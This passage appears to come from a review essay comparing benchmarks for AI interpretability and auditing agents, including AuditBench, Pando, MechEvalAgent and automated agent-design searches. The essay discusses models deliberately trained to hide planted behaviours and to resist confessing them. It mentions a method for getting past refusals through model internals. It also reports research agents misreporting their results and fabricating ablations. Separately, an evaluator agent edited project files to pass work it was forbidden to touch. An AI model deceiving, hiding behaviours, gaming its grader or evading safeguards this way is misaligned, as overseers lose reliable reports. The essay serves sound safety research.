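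The comparison somewhat favours the black-box tools. Zhong and colleagues point out that AuditBench sets no limit on black-box queries, and a single call to a scaffolded tool can put 100 prompts to the subject model, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of sampling rather than the technique. The agent also could not direct most of the white-box tools at a conversation it found suspicious, because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Several planted behaviours appear only in particular contexts, such as a discussion of a specific AI law. AuditBench therefore shows that these ready-made readings of a model's internals are less useful than a large batch of well-chosen prompts, but it is weaker evidence about white-box access that an agent can direct itself.

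Average success rates also don't show which behaviours a tool helps with. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing system that holds long conversations with a model based on a standard list of scenarios. This lowered overall success to 30.9%. But the agent found the habit of deferring to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone. It found concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone. If auditors can run several tools on one model, the best second tool may be one that scores badly on average but finds what the first one misses.

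### The same tool can help or hurt, depending on training

The usefulness of white-box tools changed with how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the subject models. This table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
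| Conversations | SFT | about the same (both near 34%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

A team would conclude that looking inside the model helps if it tested its tools only on the first kind of model, and that it does harm if it used KTO models. The leading black-box tool's success rate also depends on the planting method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool has the model continue raw text, which resembles the format of the training documents.

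On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. These comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same chat-only result. If the chat-only agent was lucky, most of the tools would fall below it together. Each tool's success rate in a group comes from 224 runs on 14 models, so at a rate of 35%, chance variation between runs gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points. The drops of 3.5 and 3.8 points are therefore weak evidence on their own. The swing of about ten points between SFT and KTO on document-trained models is more convincing, at roughly two standard errors.

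Tuning may explain some of the favourable result. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 28 SFT models, adjusting settings such as the steering strength and the SAE filter. Their main example of an SAE helping comes from these 12. On the document-trained SFT model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

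Nobody knows which of the four recipes produces models most like a frontier model with a real hidden tendency, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of subject model. A single average over the four groups depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark's builders chose to include. It would be more informative to report the groups separately and prefer a tool that does reasonably well in all of them, as one would with Pando's three kinds of explanation.

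Planting a behaviour can also add others by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the agent's transcripts, they found that some models kept writing past the end of their reply and invented a response from the user. They traced this to an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. An agent that had correctly reported this habit would have been wrong according to the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also find problems in the base model that nobody planted.

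### Tools that work alone and fail in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with quick checks that didn't involve the agent. In one, they gave a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for the planted behaviour, and they counted the subject models for which at least 10% of the pieces were strong evidence. They call it a tool-to-agent gap when a tool does well on such tests but doesn't help the agent. Since Haiku is also the model behind the agent, the gap can't be due only to Haiku being unable to read the output.

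One of the three proposed explanations is that agents make too little use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version of the tool reliably reveals, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the agent could prefill the subject model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

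Noisy output also leads agents away from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the subject model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the chat-only agent almost never raised. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on the false confessions. On document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

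The remaining explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour. One subject model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. The agent made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent read this as flattery.

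These explanations suggest different remedies. Scaffolding addresses the first, and it raised text completion from about 35% to 58%. Filtering may reduce the noise, and Sheshadri and colleagues filtered their SAE and oracle outputs in several stages. Turning a clue into the right hypothesis probably depends more on the language model than on the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents become more capable, and a stronger model than Haiku might close much of the gap with the same tools.

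If so, AuditBench's ranking of tools applies to Haiku and could change with another agent. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this. A tool that overwhelms a weak agent could be the best choice for a strong one, while scaffolding that makes up for a weak agent's lack of initiative might add little to an agent that already writes varied prompts. It therefore makes sense to choose an agent and its tools together, though testing each extra pair would take another 896 runs at AuditBench's rate of repetition.

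Pando has a milder version of the same gap. For models without explanations, RelP raised field F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. The agent learned which fields mattered, though it still had to work out the thresholds from ten examples. Testing RelP on its own would correctly show a strong signal but overstate how much it improves the agent's predictions.

### The traces that narrow training leaves behind

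Another objection is that planted behaviours are too easy to read from a model's internals. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow datasets. Some had absorbed false facts from synthetic documents, some had trained on bad medical or financial advice, and some had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it.

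Their method compares a model before and after the narrow training. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the training topic and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted this average into a prompt and looked at which words the model predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely word was "Culinary". For one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely words, though each had a very low probability. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote also made it produce text similar to its training data.

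Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and compared it with agents that could only chat with the models. The agent with the activation differences was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad purpose of the training and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details. A benchmark built from such models would rank a tool for comparing activations very highly. If the traces come from the way researchers plant behaviours, that ranking might not hold for behaviours that arise in ordinary large-scale training.

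The likely cause is overfitting. The training examples all share a topic, so the model learns a constant push towards that topic and applies it everywhere. When Minder and colleagues removed the push, the model did worse on its narrow training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. Minder and colleagues say other problems may remain.

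Sheshadri and colleagues cite this work as a reason for planting behaviours in two ways. Their results partly fit the objection. Half of the demonstration transcripts were ordinary conversations, the kind of mixing Minder and colleagues recommend, and white-box tools gave almost no benefit on models trained with those transcripts. But white-box tools also stopped helping on document-trained models after KTO, which mixing can't explain. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose bad tendencies emerge more diffusely.

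The objection weakens favourable results for white-box tools more than unfavourable ones. If planted behaviours are unusually visible in activations and a tool still can't find them, the tool's failure is worse than it looks. But none of AuditBench's white-box tools compared the subject model with the original Llama, so the agent had no direct way to use traces of this kind. An auditor at an AI company would often have an earlier version of the model and could in principle make the comparison.

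Pando offers a more direct test. Zhong and colleagues retrained some of their car-buying models with one part general text, either web pages or instruction-following examples, to every four parts task data. They did this to help the SAE and circuit-tracing tools, whose features come from the original model, and did not measure whether traces had been present or whether mixing removed them. On trees with one to three fields, RelP stayed ahead of the agent without tools in every condition, with accuracy of 87.6% against 80.3% without mixing, 86.3% against 83.0% with instructions and 87.0% against 78.4% with web pages. The logit lens finished 4.4 points above the no-tool agent on the models mixed with web pages, compared with 0.3 points below it without mixing, but with only 60 models in each condition, that could easily be chance.

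Pando's design also makes it less exposed to the problem. A trace reveals the topic of the training, which the agent in Pando already knows because every input describes a car, a film or a request. The agent still has to find out which fields decide the answer. In AuditBench, by contrast, the topic is often most of the answer.

### A more favourable result for circuit tracing

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a paper at two workshops of the ICML machine-learning conference, reports better results for a white-box method that did badly on Pando. The system works on attribution graphs, the feature graphs that circuit tracing produces. Reading one usually takes an expert hours. Circuit Oracle uses several language-model agents to answer a plain-language question about a model, such as whether irrelevant features are driving a prediction, by following the graph's connections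 from one feature to the next.

Tan and colleagues tested Circuit Oracle on three tasks: detecting irrelevant features used by a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations), drawing out hidden knowledge from models trained to conceal a word, and getting past a model's refusals by changing its internal features. For each task, the underlying agents need only a prompt and a few tools, such as one that turns features up or down, and no extra training. On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat specialised methods that did not use the graph.

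That is encouraging, but it covers ties as well as wins, and a tie with a simpler method that needs no graph would be a reason to choose the simpler method. The hidden-word task also uses the kind of model in which Minder and colleagues found readable traces, so success there may be partly due to the narrow training. The three tasks were chosen to show what the system can do, whereas Pando compared its tools on hundreds of randomly generated rules.

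Two differences could explain why graphs helped here and not on Pando. Pando gave GPT-5.1 the graph as one very long block of text, while Circuit Oracle's agents follow it step by step and choose where to look next. AuditBench's results with scaffolded tools suggest that how a technique is presented to an agent can matter more than the technique itself. The tasks also differed. Seeing what the model represents may be enough to find a concealed word, and feature-based tools did detect such representations in Pando. But Pando's task was to find which fields decide an answer, which requires tracing causes.

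Running Circuit Oracle's agents on Pando would help separate these explanations. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B partly because existing circuit-tracing software works on it, and they released all 720 models. If the agents still did no better than an agent with only the ten examples, the problem would probably be the graphs or the questions they can be used to answer. If they did better, Pando's low score for circuit tracing would mostly reflect how the graph was given to GPT-5.1.

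## Can an agent reach the right answer without doing the research?

An agent can work out what a component does by experimenting on it, but it can also remember the answer from a published paper or guess it from the task. The subject model may also output a description of its own rule, a shortcut that Zhong and colleagues controlled for in Pando. A score based only on the final answer is the same in every case. Haklay and colleagues studied how much this matters by having an agent redo six circuit analyses published by human researchers.

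### An agent and a one-shot baseline

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. For each task, it receives 20 example prompts and the list of components in the published circuit, and it studies the components one at a time. It can look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and run activation patching on prompts it writes itself. A separate call to Claude then uses the agent's descriptions to group components that do the same job, without running further experiments.

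| Task | What the subject model does | Subject model | Circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Completes a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | Picks an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Predicts the third letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
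| Coloured Objects | Gives the colour of an object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity Tracking | Says which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The published analyses serve as the answer key. GPT-5 acts as judge, reading each of the agent's descriptions and picking the closest one from the published descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores:

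- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components for which the judge picks the right published description.
- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the agent's description of each group. It is the share of the group's members that have the published role the judge picked, averaged over groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the wording. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible line up, and reports the share that do. If the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}, the score is 4/5.

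Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system that can't choose its experiments. This baseline runs every tool on ten of the prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for patching, and Claude reads the results once before writing its description. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over the whole study and did about as well as the baseline. Neither consistently matched the published analyses, though Haklay and colleagues describe both as competitive with them.

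Part of the reason may be that the agent starts with much of the evidence. Its instructions include attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. One published trace covers head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which the original researchers called a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. In the starting results, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on that name. The agent wrote its first hypothesis, that the head identifies the recipient, before running any experiments of its own.

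The agent then tested this idea with other verbs, with three people in the sentence and with non-human characters. It concluded that the head responds to people but not to companies. Even if that is right, it couldn't raise the score, because the judge can only choose among the published descriptions. Haklay and colleagues consider this ability to revise and refine a hypothesis a key advantage of the agent, but none of their three scores rewards it.

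Some of the answer keys are also easy to match. In Greater-Than, one published group contains all four MLPs and the other all eight heads, so an agent could get the grouping right just by sorting components by type. In Entity Tracking, 40 of the 64 heads have the same role, fetching the object from the right box. An agent that gave every head this role would score about 63% on component functionality. With keys like these, an agent that investigates carefully could easily score close to one that doesn't.

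### Published answers can be wrong

The answer key may be incomplete, as with the Pythia head whose "previous-token" label often didn't fit. Haklay and colleagues found that the agent and the baseline also disagreed with the key on several of the 40 object-fetching heads, so they ran three tests on each of those heads, using 500 examples.

If the label is right, a head should attend most strongly to the correct object, and its output should not favour a different one. Patching the head, which means replacing its output with that from another prompt, should lower the probability of the right answer. But 28 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples. Head 5 in layer 24 did so in only 17%, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66%, according to the logit lens. Patching this head raised the probability of the right answer in 18% of examples.

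These tests are not conclusive either. A head can contribute to the answer without giving the correct object its highest attention weight, and 40 heads may together produce an effect that few of them produce alone. But an agent would probably lose a point for describing head 5 accurately and gain it for repeating the published label.

### Remembering and guessing

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access. The answer printed in the paper identifies 16 of the circuit's 18 heads by layer and head number and puts them in the right groups, but wrongly adds two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. A judge that knows the answer might read details into a vague description that the agent didn't provide.

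A benchmark builder who looked only for suspiciously high scores or copied phrases would have missed this. In its ordinary output, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system did once call head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover". The scores on IOI weren't perfect either, even though Claude essentially knew the published findings.

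Claude could get close to a paper's conclusions without remembering the paper. When asked about the Entity Tracking circuit, it said every time that it didn't know the circuit, but it then often described how such a circuit would have to tie each object to its box, find the box named in the question, and copy the object from there. This broadly matches the published account. Haklay and colleagues point out that only a few well-known behaviours have published circuits, so there are few plausible roles to choose from and a guess is often right.

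### What noise in the evidence reveals

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments on IOI at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. For each result they made a randomly shuffled copy and mixed the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the results are genuine, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are pure noise. The noise made little difference up to $\alpha = 0.7$, but above that both the agent and the one-shot system did much worse. If Claude were only reciting what it remembered, its accuracy should have stayed about the same as $\alpha$ rose.

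Haklay and colleagues say the flat part could mean that Claude was relying on memory, or that it could still see the real pattern through the noise. The second explanation is quite plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name keeps about 0.26, and the shuffled copy puts about 0.61 on some other token. That larger peak is misleading on a single prompt. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the smaller one stays on the recipient, and anyone comparing ten prompts could notice. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the real peak shrinks to about 0.09 and is much harder to see.

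Haklay and colleagues seem right to conclude from the drop at high noise that memorisation alone can't explain the results. However, the noise replaces real evidence with false evidence, and the agent's instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. The experiment therefore shows that bad evidence can override Claude's memory, but not how much memory helps when the evidence is good, because memory and evidence then agree. They also ran it only on IOI, so it doesn't show how much of the score on Entity Tracking came from informed guessing.

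Giving Claude no results, or testing it on a circuit published after its training data ends, would better show whether it is recalling the answer. Khan and colleagues took the second approach when they chose the Llama-3 addition circuit for their case study, and they left IOI out of their benchmark because agents might remember it.

### Scoring a grouping without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the model predicts. They swap the QK weights (where a head attends) and the OV weights (what it copies) separately. After each swap, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is

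$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

measured over 40 examples of the task. They then compute a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits a set of distances. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

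The table gives these scores for random groups, the published groups and the average of each system's runs. The last column is Kendall's τ between the groupings' silhouette scores and their component assignment accuracy. It is 1 if the two measures always rank groupings in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-shot | Kendall's τ (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
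| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 (<0.01) |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 (0.81) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 (0.02) |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 (<0.01) |

The published groups beat random ones everywhere, so the distance reflects something that human researchers also noticed. Both systems also beat random groups, but the comparison favors them. They grouped heads separately for each token position, as instructed, while the random groups ignored position, and that difference alone may account for some of their lead.

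Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.74 means that the two measures agree on which of two groupings is better about 87% of the time, while 0.32 means 66% and 0.03 is about chance. The near-zero correlation on Pythia is hard to interpret. The published groups may be at fault, since this circuit has the doubtful "previous-token" label, but the swap score could equally well be a poor measure on that model. The best agent runs had higher silhouette scores than the published groups on both Pythia (0.15 against 0.10) and Acronyms (0.30 against 0.16). Without a known circuit, nobody can tell whether those runs found a better grouping.

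InterpBench's models could help here because their circuits are known, but few of them have enough heads to form several groups. Someone would have to train larger models in which several heads share each role.

The swap score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is right. An agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly, and a program could score well by running the swaps and grouping heads by distance, without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs by the same system. That is a more modest use than ranking agents, and the score would probably work well for it on GPT-2's IOI circuit.

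### Checking the code as well as the conclusion

Another approach is to grade the research itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents in many sciences, argues that a score on the final result can't distinguish sound work from work that games the grader. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered and commit to hypotheses without testing them. Reading an agent's paper may not reveal these failures. According to MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark cited in *Into the Unknown* (2026), roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalidated results.

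Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, applied this approach to interpretability. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and receives the plan, the code, the data and the final report. It answers yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

| What it checks | How | Examples of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the plan, code, results and conclusions | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Are there error bars or significance tests? |
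| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then has a fresh session redo the experiment without seeing the report | Does each block run? Are the new results within 5% of the old ones? |
| Generalizability | Tries the finding elsewhere, with up to three attempts | Does it hold for at least one example on a new model? |

The evaluator graded 30 pieces of research three times each, and an item passed only if it passed every time. An agent produced 20 of the pieces, half replicating known results, such as the IOI circuit, and half investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

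More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures sound worse than they are, partly because a block of code that crashed counts as a failure even if the agent fixed it in the next block. All 20 of the agent's projects and four of the ten human projects lacked error bars or significance tests, which alone accounts for the 80%. Human researchers passed 78.9% of all checks, only slightly more than the agent's 75.0% on replications and 75.7% on open questions.

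More seriously, key choices or conclusions lacked adequate justification in seven of the 30 projects. In the IOI replication, the agent found that its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating what it remembered of the original paper. A grader who compared only the report's conclusion with the published one might well have passed it.

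Something similar happened on an open question. The agent claimed to have found the circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In the Acronyms replication, the agent computed its main metric on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The fresh session used all the data and got 0.72, which was better than the reported 0.66.

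Tan, who worked on the evaluator, described an even less informative test in his talk. An agent working on an IOI-style problem had written a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on the agent's starting list. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an article on an early version of the system, also describes agents that claimed to have run ablations their code didn't contain. It concludes that agents know words such as "ablation" and "causality" without knowing the procedures behind them.

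### How far to trust the evaluator

Three of the human authors graded the same 30 projects with the same checklist, one person per project. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with them was above 80%, but averaged about 45% for versions that could read only the report or couldn't run the code. People spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually took under 30 minutes for the agent's projects and about an hour for the human projects.

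The agreement figure is hard to interpret because most items pass. The evaluator passed at least 75% of the items in every category, and the human graders found fewer problems than it did, so a grader that passed everything would probably agree with the humans on at least three quarters of the items. Cohen's kappa, which Khan and colleagues used for their judges, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

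The 51 extra problems are also uncertain. The human graders rated the evaluator's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. Agreement on one item, whether a block of code is redundant, was only 30% to 40%. An appendix gives an average of about 4.6 problems per project that only the evaluator found, which would make about 137 in total rather than 51. Individual cases such as the −4.2% circuit are stronger evidence because anyone can check them against the code.

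The evaluator has some of the same faults as the agents it grades. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. They also found that it was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work. It missed some errors that people caught. In a project on multilingual instructions, a human noticed that a reported effect of +0.13 came from the translation task alone, not the average over all tasks. Tan said in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

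### What models built to order solve

Semi-synthetic transformers handle the first of these problems quite well. The answer key comes from the program each model follows, not from a researcher's reading of the evidence, though it may still be inexact about details such as where a head attends. These models also make it much harder for an agent to recall the answer, at least at first. AgenticInterpBench's labels are now public, so later language models may have seen them in training. A benchmark could avoid this by training new subject models from new programs for each round.

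Guessing is still possible, and Khan and colleagues' results show how far it can go. They ran HyVE again without its testing stage, so that the agent's first hypothesis about each component went straight into its answer:

| Backbone | Component descriptions, full HyVE | Without testing | Task descriptions, full HyVE | Without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
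| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Testing helped every backbone model, and it raised Gemini's task score by 14 points. But agents that never tested anything still kept 88% to 98% of their score on component descriptions. The difference may be small partly because HyVE's tests often went wrong, and an experiment that crashes or doesn't test the main claim can't correct a bad hypothesis.

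Claude Code's results without HyVE's fixed workflow show the same thing more directly. Across 31 circuits, it intervened on the subject model in only 15. In 12 it only observed the model's activations, and in the other four it never loaded the model. Its task accuracy was 0.767, the same as HyVE's, though it did worse on component labels and descriptions. Khan and colleagues argue that a correct description still needs a causal test before it is accepted as an explanation of the mechanism, but their scores don't require one.

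A benchmark could make guessing harder by using pairs of subject models trained to give the same outputs by different methods. Sorting is a natural candidate because a small transformer can do it by position or, as in Weiss and colleagues' tests, apparently by counting. The input–output examples would be identical for both models, so an agent would have to look inside them to find out which method each one uses. The benchmark could give credit only when the agent is right about both models. This wouldn't prove that the agent had run a sound experiment, but an agent that skipped the experiments would have little basis for its answers.

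## What happens when agents search for the highest score?

Suppose a team builds $n$ designs for an interpretability agent, scores them all on a benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score. How much this helps on real research questions depends on $n$ and on the correlation $r$ between benchmark score and real success across the designs.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Measure benchmark score and real success in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution. A design with score $s$ then has an expected real success of $rs$. If the designs are independent draws, the highest score is on average $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected real gain from keeping the top scorer is therefore

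$$E[V_{\text{best}}] = r\,e_n$$

The value of $e_n$ is about 1.54 for 10 designs and 2.42 for 78, the number of variants in the automated search on Pando. The gains, in standard deviations of real success, are:

| Correlation $r$ | Best of 10 | Best of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Scoring 78 designs instead of 10 costs almost eight times as much and raises the gain by only 57%, whatever $r$ is. Ten designs scored on a benchmark with $r = 0.9$ give nearly twice the gain of 78 designs on one with $r = 0.3$. Matching that gain on the weaker benchmark would take roughly 300,000 designs. A team with money for a bigger search should probably check first whether the money could go toward a better benchmark.

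A real search strains the assumptions behind the formula. The draws are rarely independent, because most variants in an automated search are edits of an earlier variant, so 78 of them amount to fewer than 78 separate chances. (A search that builds on its successes can also raise the average of later variants, which the formula ignores.)

Nor does $r$ stay the same. People would probably estimate $r$ from a varied set of agents, such as models from different companies, but the variants in one search resemble each other. If their scores spread only a fraction $u$ as widely, and the scatter in real success at any given score doesn't change, the correlation among them becomes

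$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 1/4$, this is about 0.46. A benchmark can be excellent for telling strong agents from weak ones but mediocre for choosing between two prompts for the same agent.

The assumption that benchmark scores and real success are jointly normal matters most at the top of the ranking. It implies that expected real success keeps rising in proportion to the score, however high the score gets. That fails if a design reaches a very high score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark.

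### 78 attempts at a better agent on Pando

Zhong and colleagues ran a day-long search with Claude Code that cost about $600 in API credits, or less than $8 per variant. The starting agent combined prefilled explanations with plain gradients. During development, Claude Code could score variants only on car-buying models that had learned no explanations. Zhong and colleagues then tested Claude Code's improvements on the film and policy scenarios, and on models that give false explanations.

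Early scores were noisy. On the quickest test, which used four subject models and took about four minutes, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another because GPT's answers vary. That gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4.4 points per run, although one pair of runs gives only a rough estimate. With that much noise, the best of 78 equally good variants would look more than ten points better than it was. The whole search raised the reported score by only 5.4 points, from 78.0% to 83.4%. Claude Code noticed the problem without help and switched to a 35-minute test on 40 models, which it later ran several times per variant. It also tested on 66 unseen models twice, but never used the results to guide a decision.

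One of its first improvements was to replace plain gradients with RelP, the best white-box tool in Pando's main comparison. It then added a list of candidate rules, built by searching for thresholds on single fields that fit the ten examples. It also rewrote the prompt so that GPT-5.1 starts with one or two fields and checks its rule against every example. The table compares the final agent with RelP alone, with 90% confidence intervals:

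| Tested on | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final agent | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-buying models, as in development | 80.7 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 85.0 ± 3.4 |
| Film and policy models | 79.2 ± 2.5 | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 77.5 ± 3.4 | 80.5 ± 3.1 |
| Models with false explanations | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 79.5 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 77.5 ± 2.9 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as modest and largely within the overlap of the error bars, and the gains in field F1 as more robust. The accuracy gains could still be real, because Zhong and colleagues computed each interval separately instead of pairing the results by subject model, and both measures improve in every row. But the gains shrink as the test moves away from the models used in development, from 2.0 points to 1.4 and then 0.8 for accuracy, and from 4.9 to 3.0 and then 1.9 for F1. With intervals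 this wide, the decline could be chance, though it is what one would expect if part of the gain were specific to the car-buying models.

The search did not find a new source of information about the subject models. Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones based on SAE features, attention weights, hidden states and probing classifiers. After Zhong and colleagues encouraged it to look for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", it spent four and a half hours trying sources like these, and all of them made the agent worse. It also proposed changing the values in the input fields to see how the subject model responded, but Zhong and colleagues told it that this broke the rule against new inputs. That is a pity for interpretability, since a researcher would want an agent to think of causal experiments like this one.

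The transfer tests stay close to the original task because every scenario uses the same kind of rule. An agent tuned to the form of the answer will therefore also do well on films and policies. The candidate rules are useful largely because the planted rules split fields at thresholds. A harder test would plant rules of another form, such as a weighted sum of several fields, and check whether the final agent still beats RelP.

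### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has run larger searches outside interpretability, on problems where a program can also compute the score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

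$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's performance, $P_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's performance after training with the teacher's help, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the method's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

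The agents searched on a dataset of chat replies, where the model has to predict which of two replies is better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

That comparison favors the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably partly luck.

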